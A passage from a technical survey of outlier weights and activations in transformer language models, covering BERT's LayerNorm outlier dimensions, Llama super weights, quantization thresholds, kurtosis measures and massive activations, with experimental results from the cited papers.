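In BERT-base, the rule flags dimensions 308 and 381. Based on the published weight statistics, dimension 308 passes both tests in eight layers and dimension 381 in seven. The rule requires at least six. Many of the z-scores are extreme. In layer 11, for example, the scales average 0.817 with a standard deviation of 0.062, and the scale of dimension 308 is 1.671, a z-score of nearly 14.

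Some outliers are small, however. The scale of dimension 381 is below the mean in all 12 layers, and in six of them it is the smallest of the 768. Testing only for large scales would have missed this dimension.

### Disabling the flagged dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a dimension by setting its scale and bias to zero in every layer, so each layer outputs zero at that coordinate. In BERT-base this changes 48 weights out of roughly 110 million. They then measured the model's cross-entropy loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word) when predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen dimensions that the rule had not flagged and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

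| Model | Dimensions disabled | Original loss | Random dimensions disabled | Flagged dimensions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

With natural logarithms, the increase of 2.23 in BERT-base means that the typical probability of the correct word fell by a factor of about nine. In RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, it fell by a factor of about 350. The random dimensions made almost no difference in any of the six models.

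Disabling both dimensions of BERT-base together raises the loss by about twice the sum of their separate effects. Disabling dimension 308 alone raises the loss to 3.32 and disabling 381 alone raises it to 2.44, and these two increases add up to 1.16.

The damage also depends on the task. In BERT-base models fine-tuned on tasks from GLUE, a language understanding benchmark, disabling both dimensions lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, while disabling random pairs changed no score by more than 1.1. Disabling dimension 308 alone lowered the score by 23.4 points on judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, but by only 2.2 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Disabling dimension 381 alone lowered these scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points, respectively. Testing only one of these tasks could therefore have made one of the two dimensions seem harmless.

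Random dimensions are a weak control because their weights are mostly ordinary in size. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore also disabled the 24 scale-and-bias pairs with the largest scales in BERT-base, regardless of position, and in another run the 24 with the largest biases. The losses were 2.74 and 3.42, compared with 4.53 for the flagged dimensions. The researchers conclude that position matters as well as size, since the flagged weights affect the same coordinate throughout the model. However, dimensions 308 and 381 have the largest bias in eight of the 12 layers, so the set with the largest biases must include some of the flagged weights, which account for part of its effect.

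The same group found sensitive dimensions in four other transformers, this time by disabling dimensions one at a time and looking for the largest rise in loss. Disabling two of these dimensions together raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In GPT-2 Large, disabling a single dimension raised it only from 3.0 to 3.2. These results show that a few dimensions can matter much more than the rest, but not that the three-sigma rule would have found them.

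### Agreement across layers and thresholds set by hand

The original rule worked for four of the six models in the table. For BERT-large, Kovaleva and colleagues lowered the required share of layers from one half to one third. For RoBERTa, whose scales have a somewhat different distribution, they lowered the cut-off from three standard deviations to two.

If the rule used only one layer, lowering the cut-off to two sigmas would let in many chance results. If all the weights were independent and normally distributed, a dimension would pass both three-sigma tests in a given layer with probability 0.0027². With 768 dimensions, that gives about 0.006 false marks per layer. At two sigmas, the probability is 0.0455², which gives about 1.6 false marks per layer and 19 in a 12-layer model. The third step of the rule removes nearly all of them by requiring a dimension to pass in at least six of the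 12 layers. Even at two sigmas, this reduces the expected number of false flags to below 10⁻¹⁰.

Real LayerNorm weights have heavier tails than this calculation assumes. A normal distribution would put about two of 768 values beyond three standard deviations, but the layers of BERT-base have between 4 and 24 such scales and between 2 and 9 such biases. If scales and biases were independent, these counts would produce about 0.08 false marks per layer, 14 times the figure for a normal distribution. Agreement across layers would still easily rule out chance if the layers were independent. A dimension with marks in six layers is not a coincidence, but the marks aren't six independent pieces of evidence, because the layers train together and all write to the same residual stream.

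The hand-set thresholds are a problem mainly for anyone who wants to apply the rule to a new model. The evidence that the flagged dimensions matter comes from disabling them, so it doesn't depend on the threshold used to find them. But if the original rule of three standard deviations flagged nothing in a new model, that would be weak evidence that the model has no important outliers. That threshold was too strict for RoBERTa, whose performance fell the most of the six models when its outliers were disabled.

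The rule's results also depend on when in training it is applied. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium from scratch and saved it every 2,000 steps. Some scales and biases began to move away from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss began to fall. By the end, the scale and bias of one dimension, number 417, were both more than three standard deviations from the mean, whereas the released BERT-medium has two outlier dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that how far these weights are from the others might indicate when pretraining is complete, but they did not test this.

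The positions also vary between training runs of the same architecture. The copies of BERT-base distributed by Google and Hugging Face have outliers in different dimensions and with different signs, so a list of positions from one copy can't be used for the other.

### Locating a single weight from activation spikes

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that much larger models can depend on a single weight. Their main example is Llama-7B, which has about seven billion. The weight is in a feed-forward block. In Llama models, this block first expands a token's vector with two matrices and multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. A third matrix, the down-projection W, then brings the vector back to its original length. Each output coordinate j is a sum over the expanded inputs x:

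y(j) = W(j,1) x(1) + W(j,2) x(2) + …

If one input x(k) and the weight W(j,k) that multiplies it are both far larger than the others, their product dominates the sum and y(j) ≈ W(j,k) x(k). A spike in the output then leads back to a single weight. The search takes four steps:

1. Run one prompt through the model and record the largest input and the largest output of the down-projection in every layer.
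2. Find an early layer where both spike. In Llama-7B this is layer 2, counting from zero.
3. Read off the coordinates. The input spike is at 7003 and the output spike at 3968, so the suspect is the weight in row 3968 and column 7003.
4. Set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the large spikes are mostly gone.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have at most three such weights, which they call super weights. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. The output spike is the massive activation that Sun and colleagues described. The super weight writes to coordinate 2533 in LLaMA2-7B and coordinate 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and both coordinates are on Sun and colleagues' lists of massive activations. The method therefore finds an outlier weight by testing activations for outliers.

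Removing the super weight from Llama-7B has a very large effect. The accuracies below are averages over seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and the perplexities are for Wikipedia text.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
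| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Without the super weight, the model produces gibberish and favours very common tokens. The probability of a comma rises about tenfold and that of "the" about twofold. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the altered model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

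The last row of the table shows how much of the damage comes from shrinking the massive activation. Removing the super weight shrinks this activation by 75%. Yu and colleagues restored the activation at the layer where it first appears and estimate that this recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy. That estimate may be too high, because two of the seven benchmark scores after restoration match the original model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. On the other five benchmarks, the recovery is about 31%. Either way, most of the damage remains, so the super weight must also affect the model in other ways.

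Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3 and found that some increases slightly improved accuracy, from 70.12% to 70.51% at best, so there is no sign that the weight is too large. They chose the best factor using the same benchmarks, so the gain may be partly luck. They also found that the super weights of two instruction-tuned models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, are at the same coordinates as in their base models.

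A similar pattern occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are crucial to the model.

### Size compared with what?

Ranking the weights in Llama-7B by size would not have singled out the super weight, since some of the 7,000 weights that the model can work without are larger. Yu and colleagues found that the super weights were always among the top 0.05% of outlier weights, which the compression method SqueezeLLM keeps at full precision. But in a model with seven billion weights, 0.05% is 3.5 million candidates.

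Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested size as a criterion more directly. They first set the super weights to zero in five models, using Yu and colleagues' coordinates, and confirmed that each model collapsed. In OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, removing two weights raised the perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. They then removed the two largest down-projection weights from each of five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of 1.20, against 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so the absolute size of a weight is a poor indicator of its importance in a different model.

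Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that removing super weights does not damage all language models. Their experiment cannot establish this, because in the five models that showed no damage they removed the largest weights without searching for activation spikes. These models may have super weights that were not among the largest weights removed.

Size does work in some models if the comparison set is much narrower. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, needed to find weights that their compression method would distort. They examined each column of a weight matrix separately, that is, all the weights that multiply the same input, and selected a column if

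largest magnitude in the column / median magnitude in the column ≥ 1,000

This rule needs no prompt and no activations. It recovered the published super weight positions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B from the weights alone.

The threshold of 1,000 times the median is far above what normally distributed weights would produce. In a column of 4,096 such weights, the largest magnitude is typically about six times the median. If the weights in a column centre on zero, the median magnitude equals the MAD, so a ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a modified z-score of about 675. The ordinary z-score cannot exceed 64 for 4,096 values. Because the threshold is relative to the column's median, a super weight can be smaller than thousands of other weights in the model and still be far larger than the rest of its column, where nearly all weights are close to zero.

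This result shows that a super weight can be found without activations, but it covers only three models, all from the Llama family. Ren and colleagues also worked with Mistral-7B, but they do not list the position that Yu and colleagues published for that model among those their rule recovered. They add a second rule for models whose massive activations do not come from a spike in the weights. This rule estimates the typical size of each input from the stored weights and selects inputs at least 100 times the average for the matrix. They do not report on any of the five models in which the size ranking failed, so it remains open whether the column rule would do better on those models.

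The activation search needs only one run of the model, so the column rule saves little work. The search also measures the effect directly, and its results are fairly stable across inputs. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions appeared for every sample, and 58 appeared at least once. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model. A consistent spike is therefore a good reason to test a weight, but only a removal experiment can establish that the model depends on it.

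### Training only the flagged weights

If a model depends heavily on a few weights, training only those weights might be an efficient way to teach it a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four answer options. They froze all but a chosen few weights and trained those for three passes through the data.

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Number | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
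|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super weights and adjacent entries | about 37,000 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so training the super weights destroyed the model's ability to answer the questions. OLMo-7B fell just as far, from 73.3% to about 26%. Training the same number of random weights improved OLMo-1B slightly. Applying LoRA to the down-projections also improved OLMo-1B, to 68.77%. LoRA changes every entry of a matrix through a small number of shared parameters. The failure therefore does not come from training few weights or from training this kind of matrix.

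In this experiment, "super weight" has a much looser meaning than before. Yu and colleagues list two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so a set of 100 or 4,096 must consist mostly of other weights. According to the paper's methods section, the set contains the weights with the largest magnitudes, but according to its limitations section, the training used the coordinates found from activation spikes. The result is best read as applying to a large group of outlier weights that may include the true super weights. The random control is also limited to a single run on the smaller model.

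Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to large, uncoordinated changes. The trained outliers moved by 8.2% of their value on average and by up to 31%. But percentage change is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so about 420 steps at a rate of 0.0001 could move any weight by up to 0.04. That is a fifth of the average outlier's size, but about ten times that of a typical neighbouring weight. The random weights could therefore change far more in relative terms, yet the model still improved when they were trained. The paper also proposes a mechanism that fits better, which it presents as plausible but does not prove. When an outlier weight multiplies a very large input, any change to the weight produces a large change in the output, which can lead to larger gradients and further large changes.

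### Necessary weights and defective weights

Like the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, the flagged weights in BERT and Llama were necessary parts of working models, not defects. This holds only for the strongest outliers, since removing 7,000 other large weights barely affected Llama-7B. When compressing a model, Yu and colleagues therefore clip every weight beyond a chosen z-score and then restore the super weight to its original value.

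A model can sometimes learn to compensate for the loss of weights it would otherwise depend on. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled dimensions 308 and 381 before fine-tuning BERT-base, the fine-tuned models scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points lower than usual, because the rest of the network had compensated during training. The large losses occurred when they removed the dimensions from a finished model without training it further.

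A model that depends on so few weights is also easy to sabotage. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that an attacker could degrade BERT by changing a handful of weights, and they recommend comparing a checksum of the deployed file with that of the trained weights. An outlier test based on weight size would be a poor substitute. Setting the super weight of Llama-7B to zero ruins the model but also removes an extreme value, so the test would find less wrong with the ruined model than with the healthy one.

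## The 6.0 threshold for outlier features

Outlier features are coordinates of the residual stream that are unusually large for many tokens and in many layers. They attracted attention because they interfere with quantization, which saves memory by storing weights or activations with fewer bits. A test from 2022 identifies them with a fixed threshold of 6.0. The threshold worked in the models its designers chose it for, but the test found no outlier features in a later set of models, including some that quantization damaged.

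### How one activation spoils the others

The simplest 8-bit method, absmax quantization, turns each number x into an integer between −127 and 127:

integer = round(127 × x / largest magnitude)

To recover the number, the computer multiplies the integer by the largest magnitude and divides by 127. The recoverable values are therefore evenly spaced, and the largest magnitude sets the spacing. The table shows four activations in a vector whose largest magnitude is 3.5, and the same four after adding an activation of 60 to the vector.

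| Original value | Recovered without the outlier | Recovered with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.193 | 0 |
| −0.7 | −0.689 | −0.472 |
| 1.5 | 1.488 | 1.417 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.307 |

The outlier widens the spacing from 0.028 to 0.47. The outlier itself is quantized without error, but 0.2 rounds to zero and −0.7 shrinks by a third. These magnitudes are realistic. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary coordinates in its models usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5, while the most common outlier feature in a model with 13 billion parameters has a median value of −58.

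Vector-wise quantization gives each token's vector and each column of the weight matrix its own scale. This confines an outlier's effect to one token, but an outlier feature is large for most tokens, so most token vectors contain an outlier. A separate scale for each coordinate would isolate the outlier. However, a matrix product sums over the coordinates, and the computer can do that sum in integers and rescale it afterwards only if all the terms share one scale.

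### How Dettmers and colleagues chose 6.0

Dettmers and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude is at least 6.0

- in at least 25% of the layers, and
- for at least 6% of the tokens.

They chose 6.0 because quantization barely worsened perplexity at that threshold. Their method, also called LLM.int8(), uses 16-bit precision to multiply coordinates in which at least one value exceeds the threshold, multiplies the rest in 8-bit, and adds the results. They set the other two conditions so that the rule would find a single outlier feature in their smallest model, which has about 120 million parameters. Those two conditions are used only to describe the models, not to quantize them.

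| Parameters | Original perplexity | 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 8-bit, vector-wise | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the method moved at most seven coordinates to 16 bits, so more than 99.9% of the values stayed in 8 bits. The models depended on those few coordinates, as BERT and Llama depend on their extreme weights. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

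The threshold of 6.0 is an absolute magnitude, not six standard deviations. The two are easy to confuse because LayerNorm gives each vector a standard deviation of 1 before applying its trained scales and biases. If every scale were 1 and every bias 0, a magnitude of 6.0 would be exactly six standard deviations. Trained scales differ between models, so in general the two rules disagree. Masking can also make them disagree, because a few very large coordinates raise the standard deviation without changing the 6.0 threshold.

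The rule does find outlier features in some later models. Sun and colleagues applied it to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, counting a coordinate only if it passed on more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model. None was in a coordinate with massive activations, which are far above 6.0 but occur at too few tokens to meet the 6% condition.

Dettmers and colleagues also reported that outlier features abruptly spread to every layer as models grew from 6 billion to 6.7 billion parameters. But the models on either side of this jump are EleutherAI's GPT-J and a model from Meta, so they differ in more than size. Among Meta's models, the share of affected layers was 64% at 1.3 billion parameters, 52% at 2.7 billion and 100% at 6.7 billion. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the spread against perplexity instead of size, it was gradual. Separating the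 effect of size from that of training required models that differed in only one respect at a time.

### Changing one training choice at a time

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained such models at the research lab Cohere For AI. They kept the architecture fixed and trained versions with 6 billion parameters from scratch for up to 75,000 steps, varying four choices:

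- weight decay of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1;
- gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit, either at a limit of 1 or switched off;
- dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs to zero during training, with a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8;
- the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16, which covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision.

They then applied vector-wise 8-bit quantization to the weights and activations and measured the change in accuracy on eight language tasks. Without clipping, the model with weight decay 0.1 lost 0.09% of its accuracy, and the model with weight decay 0.001 lost 1.36%. Clipping removed the loss at weight decay 0.001. More dropout and the use of fp16 each increased the loss from quantization. The largest loss, 1.73%, came from combining fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01.

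The best combination was weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping at 1, no dropout and bf16. Ahmadian and colleagues used it to train models with 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters to completion. The largest averaged 77.31% before quantization and 77.39% after. Elsewhere they report a drop of about 0.25% for this model, but that is still far smaller than the drop of about 42% on three of the tasks for OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size. Large models can therefore be trained without the sensitivity to quantization that Dettmers and colleagues had associated with scale.

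Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether counting outlier features could have predicted which models would degrade. With the 6.0 threshold, they found none in any 6-billion-parameter version or any fully trained model. They then repeated the original tuning procedure and found that 4.2 was the lowest threshold that would flag a single coordinate in their fully trained 410-million-parameter model. They also tried an adaptive threshold that flagged values more than four standard deviations above the mean of the token's own vector. In all three cases, a coordinate had to exceed the threshold on each of 20 text samples.

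| Model | Change in accuracy after quantization | 6.0 rule | 4.2 rule | Four-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, weight decay 0.1, no clipping | −0.09% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, weight decay 0.001, no clipping | −1.36% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, bf16, weight decay 0.01 | +0.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.1 | −0.8% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6B, fp16, weight decay 0.01 | −1.73% | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 6B, fully trained | −0.6% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
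| 410M, fully trained | −0.8% | 0 | 1 | 55 |

The 4.2 rule flagged the most damaged model but missed the second most damaged. The four-sigma rule flagged two coordinates each in the model that lost 0.09% and the model that lost 1.36%, and it flagged 55 in a small model that lost less than 1%.

Some of these losses are too small to rank the models reliably. One of the eight tasks has only 100 questions, yet it counts as much as the others. In the fp16 model with weight decay 0.1, three more wrong answers on that task account for about three quarters of the total loss. The two largest losses are clearer, but the four-sigma rule still doesn't separate one of those two models from the model that lost almost nothing.

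### Why the adaptive threshold did not help

Unlike a cut-off in absolute units, the four-sigma rule adjusts to the scale of each vector. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes any difference in overall spread between models. If every activation in a model doubled, the rule would flag the same coordinates, even though the spacing between quantized values would also double.

Counting coordinates also hides how large each outlier is. A coordinate at five standard deviations and one at forty both count as one outlier. If each is the largest in its vector, and the vectors have the same standard deviation, the second makes the quantized values eight times as coarse. The 55 flagged coordinates in the small model are unlikely to be chance results, since each passed repeatedly, but all of them could be only moderately large, and none met the conditions of the 6.0 rule.

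Ahmadian and colleagues found that several measures of spread gave a better account of the damage. In one attention layer, they compared the fp16 and bf16 versions of the 6-billion-parameter model:

- The rounding error in the activations was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 version, and the standard deviation within each token's vector was also much larger.
- The trained scales of the preceding LayerNorm varied twice as much.
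- The spectral norm of the weight matrix, its largest singular value, was four times as large. This norm limits how much the matrix can amplify a rounding error.

Most other layers showed the same pattern. Weight decay probably acts partly through the last of these measures, because under AdamW typical weight size depends on the ratio of learning rate to weight decay.

Variation in LayerNorm scales is informative when comparing versions of one model but can mislead when comparing model families. The 6-billion-parameter OPT model, which is sensitive to quantization, had 27.7 times the rounding error and 1.8 times the spread of Ahmadian and colleagues' own 6-billion-parameter Cohere model, but its LayerNorm scales were all exactly 1. The BLOOM model tolerates quantization fairly well, yet its scales varied five times as much as those of the Cohere model. The paper proposes no cut-off for any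 of these measures, and the rounding error directly measures the harm that the other measures should predict.

Later outlier rules mostly base their cut-offs on the model's own activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) flags a coordinate if it is among the largest 1% of activations in its layer on at least half of the inputs. In eight models, this rule flagged between 4 and 36 coordinates, which were on average at least eight standard deviations above the mean. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) requires a coordinate's average to be a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean of the whole activation matrix. It also requires the coordinate to vary little, which excludes coordinates that are large for only a few tokens.

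Some quantization methods don't use a magnitude threshold. According to *OASIS* (2025), they either select the k largest activations each time the model runs or choose a fixed list of coordinates from sample data. This suits compression, where the aim is to decide which values to give more bits. It doesn't show whether a model has outliers, because some values are always the k largest.

### Kurtosis, a measure with no cut-off

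He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, measure how unevenly activation size is distributed across coordinates, without deciding which ones are outliers. For each coordinate j, they first compute s(j), the root mean square of its activations over many tokens. The kurtosis of a layer with d coordinates is then

kurtosis = average of s(j)⁴ / (average of s(j)²)²

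For any layer, the ratio lies between 1, when all coordinates have the same typical size, and d, when only one coordinate is nonzero. If that coordinate has size a, the numerator is a⁴/d and the denominator is a⁴/d², which gives d. Doubling all the activations doesn't change the ratio. Ordinary kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, but this version is 1 for a layer of normally distributed activations if every coordinate has a mean of zero and the same variance.

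As with ordinary kurtosis, the largest values dominate the result. In a layer with 768 coordinates, one coordinate five times the size of the others gives a kurtosis of 1.7, and one twenty times their size gives 91. A massive activation can have the same effect as an outlier feature, because an activation of 2,500 at one token out of 2,048 contributes as much to s(j) as a value of 55 at every token.

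He and colleagues also use the max-median ratio, which divides the largest magnitude in each token's vector by the median magnitude and averages the result over tokens. The two measures were highly correlated in their experiments.

They tracked kurtosis during training and changed the optimizer and the architecture to see what raised it. Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced it without slowing training in the models they tried. Increasing ε, a small constant that limits how much AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, did the same, but at 7 billion parameters it slowed learning considerably.

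The optimizers Shampoo and SOAP reduced kurtosis much more. AdamW scales the step of each weight separately. SOAP first rotates the weights into directions derived from the gradients, applies AdamW there and rotates back. Outlier features shrank with this rotation, so scaling each weight separately seems to be part of their cause.

Normalization also contributes to outlier features. Kovaleva and colleagues had linked outliers in BERT to the trained weights of LayerNorm, but He and colleagues found high kurtosis even with a normalization layer that had no trained weights. They then designed the Outlier Protected block, which removes the usual normalization layers. To keep training stable, it scales down each block's contribution to the residual stream and normalizes the queries and keys inside the attention block. At 1.2 billion parameters, the standard and Outlier Protected models both reached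 a perplexity of 13.9, but kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in one layer of the standard model and at about 20 in the Outlier Protected model. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the Outlier Protected model, with a similar loss.

The vectors for different tokens were most alike in the layers with the highest kurtosis. In the standard model's worst layer, their average similarity exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The link is plausible because if all tokens have nearly the same vector, any coordinate that is large for one token is large for all.

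### Kurtosis and quantization damage

He and colleagues then applied 8-bit quantization to small OPT models with 125 million parameters. They tested the standard and Outlier Protected designs, along with gated attention from *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). That paper traces outliers to training that pushes attention heads to leave the residual stream unchanged. This requires attention weights of exactly zero, and training produces ever larger values as it drives the weights toward zero. A gate makes the head easier to switch off.

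| Design and optimizer | Kurtosis | Original perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, AdamW with default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard, AdamW, no dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| The same with a larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Standard, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention, AdamW, no dropout, higher learning rate | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
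| Outlier Protected, AdamW, no dropout, higher learning rate | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

All the models with a kurtosis of 12 or less lost little performance when quantized. Among the others, kurtosis was a poor predictor of the loss. The standard model with the highest kurtosis had a lower 8-bit perplexity than the two with lower values, although the results varied a lot between repeated quantizations. The gated model had a higher kurtosis than the default standard model but lost far less performance, and a cut-off at 20 would have rejected a usable model.

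Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, found that the relationship did not hold across six optimizers. They trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, matching validation loss among models of the same size, and then quantized weights and activations to 4 bits. As in the earlier work, higher learning rates increased the max-median ratio with every optimizer. But neither this ratio nor kurtosis correlated with accuracy after quantization. Muon had the lowest ratios, yet its largest model scored 47.75% after quantization, compared with 62.51% for AdamW. Shampoo had the highest ratios and scored 63.88%.

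Their explanation concerns how errors travel through the network. They measured the squared relative difference between the original and quantized activations after each layer and split it exactly into three terms:

total error = inherited error + new error + interaction

Each layer's error combines error inherited from earlier layers with new error from quantizing the layer itself. An outlier measure can at best predict the new error, but inherited error made up nearly all of the total in almost every case. Models trained with Muon had few outliers, yet their linear layers amplified inherited errors the most. The total error at the end of the network did correlate strongly with accuracy, but computing it requires quantizing the model and running both the original and quantized versions.

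This also explains why outlier measures work better within single layers. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.97 between a layer's quantization error and the variance of its coordinate magnitudes, after excluding four layers that did not fit. Such a measure can show where new error enters a model without predicting how much accuracy the whole model will lose.

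The two optimizer studies differ in too many ways to say exactly where kurtosis stops being useful. He and colleagues used 8 bits and small OPT models, while Vlassis and colleagues used 4 bits and a newer architecture. SOAP gave the best results in the first study but had the worst accuracy of the six optimizers at 760 million parameters in the second. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports a weaker version of the relationship in fine-tuned models. Models trained with Muon lost less than those trained with Adam on six of eight benchmarks but had clearly lower activation kurtosis on only four.

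### Training without outlier features

More recent work has trained larger models that avoid outlier features from the start. *μnit Scaling* (2025) describes a method for training in 8-bit floating point and applies it to models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. In the layers examined, the inputs to these models' attention and feed-forward blocks had no outliers, whereas conventionally trained models had them at every size. The paper does not identify the mechanism and says only that its models may be easier to quantize.

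Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (Park et al., 2025) addresses several suspected causes at once. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), it combines Muon, a normalization layer with a single trained scale, and an extra projection for the token embeddings. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens performed much better after 4-bit quantization than one trained with Adam. The survey cautions that the optimizer's contribution is hard to separate from that of the architectural changes. Vlassis and colleagues' poor 4-bit results with Muon suggest that the optimizer alone is not enough.

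A single method may also not remove every kind of extreme activation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) finds that attention heads' tendency to focus on the first token and the outliers that appear across all tokens are separate phenomena that need different remedies.

A model that never develops outlier features can learn to predict text as well as one that does, as the matching perplexities of the Outlier Protected models show. This is true even though zeroing outlier features can ruin a finished model that has them. A model can therefore be healthy even if the 6.0 rule finds no outlier features in it.

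## Massive activations across training and across model families

A fixed cut-off such as 6.0 depends on the scale of a model's activations. The usual rule for massive activations adds a relative condition. Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if

- its magnitude exceeds 100, and
- it is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state.

They describe this definition as loose. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state with a median of 0.2, the second condition requires a magnitude of about 200, and four activations meet it. The fifth-largest, at 156.9, is above 100 but only about 800 times the median. The first condition matters only when the median is below 0.1, because otherwise 1,000 times the median is already at least 100.

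Massive activations occur at very few tokens, unlike outlier features. They typically appear at the first token of a text, and in some models also at full stops, line breaks or words such as "of". In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, they shared no coordinates with outlier features.

### What massive activations do

An attention head gives each token it can read from a weight, and these weights must add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to collect still has to put its weight somewhere. In most language models it goes to the first token or to punctuation, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Massive activations help to create the sink in four steps:

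1. A normalization layer divides the token's vector by its root mean square. If one coordinate out of 4,096 is far larger than the rest, it becomes about √4,096 = 64, and the others shrink almost to zero.
2. The sink token therefore enters the attention block as nearly the same vector in every text, which gives it nearly the same key and value.
3. The queries of other tokens match this key better than they match most ordinary keys, so the sink receives most of the attention.
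4. The head then adds nearly the same vector to every later token.

Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input. To test this, they trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra trainable key and value in each attention head. This model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. Three other ways of adding a bias did not prevent them.

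An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, argue instead that the sink mainly scales down what a head collects from other tokens. The attention the sink receives varies widely between heads and tokens, and its value vector is small. Both accounts treat the large values as a normal part of the network.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing the spike at the output of a down-projection in LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity from 4.4 to 1.3 million. Zeroing the spike at the input, which should remove the same massive activation, left perplexity at 4.4. The paper concludes that most massive activations can be removed without harm, which is hard to reconcile with its first result and with Sun and colleagues' experiments.

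The normalization step also makes the exact size of a massive activation unimportant. In the example above, raising the large coordinate from 2,500 to 25,000 still gives 64 after normalization. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that when a model was trained without weight decay, its largest activations exceeded 12,000, but neither perplexity nor the strength of the attention sinks improved.

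### The criterion in 24 newer models

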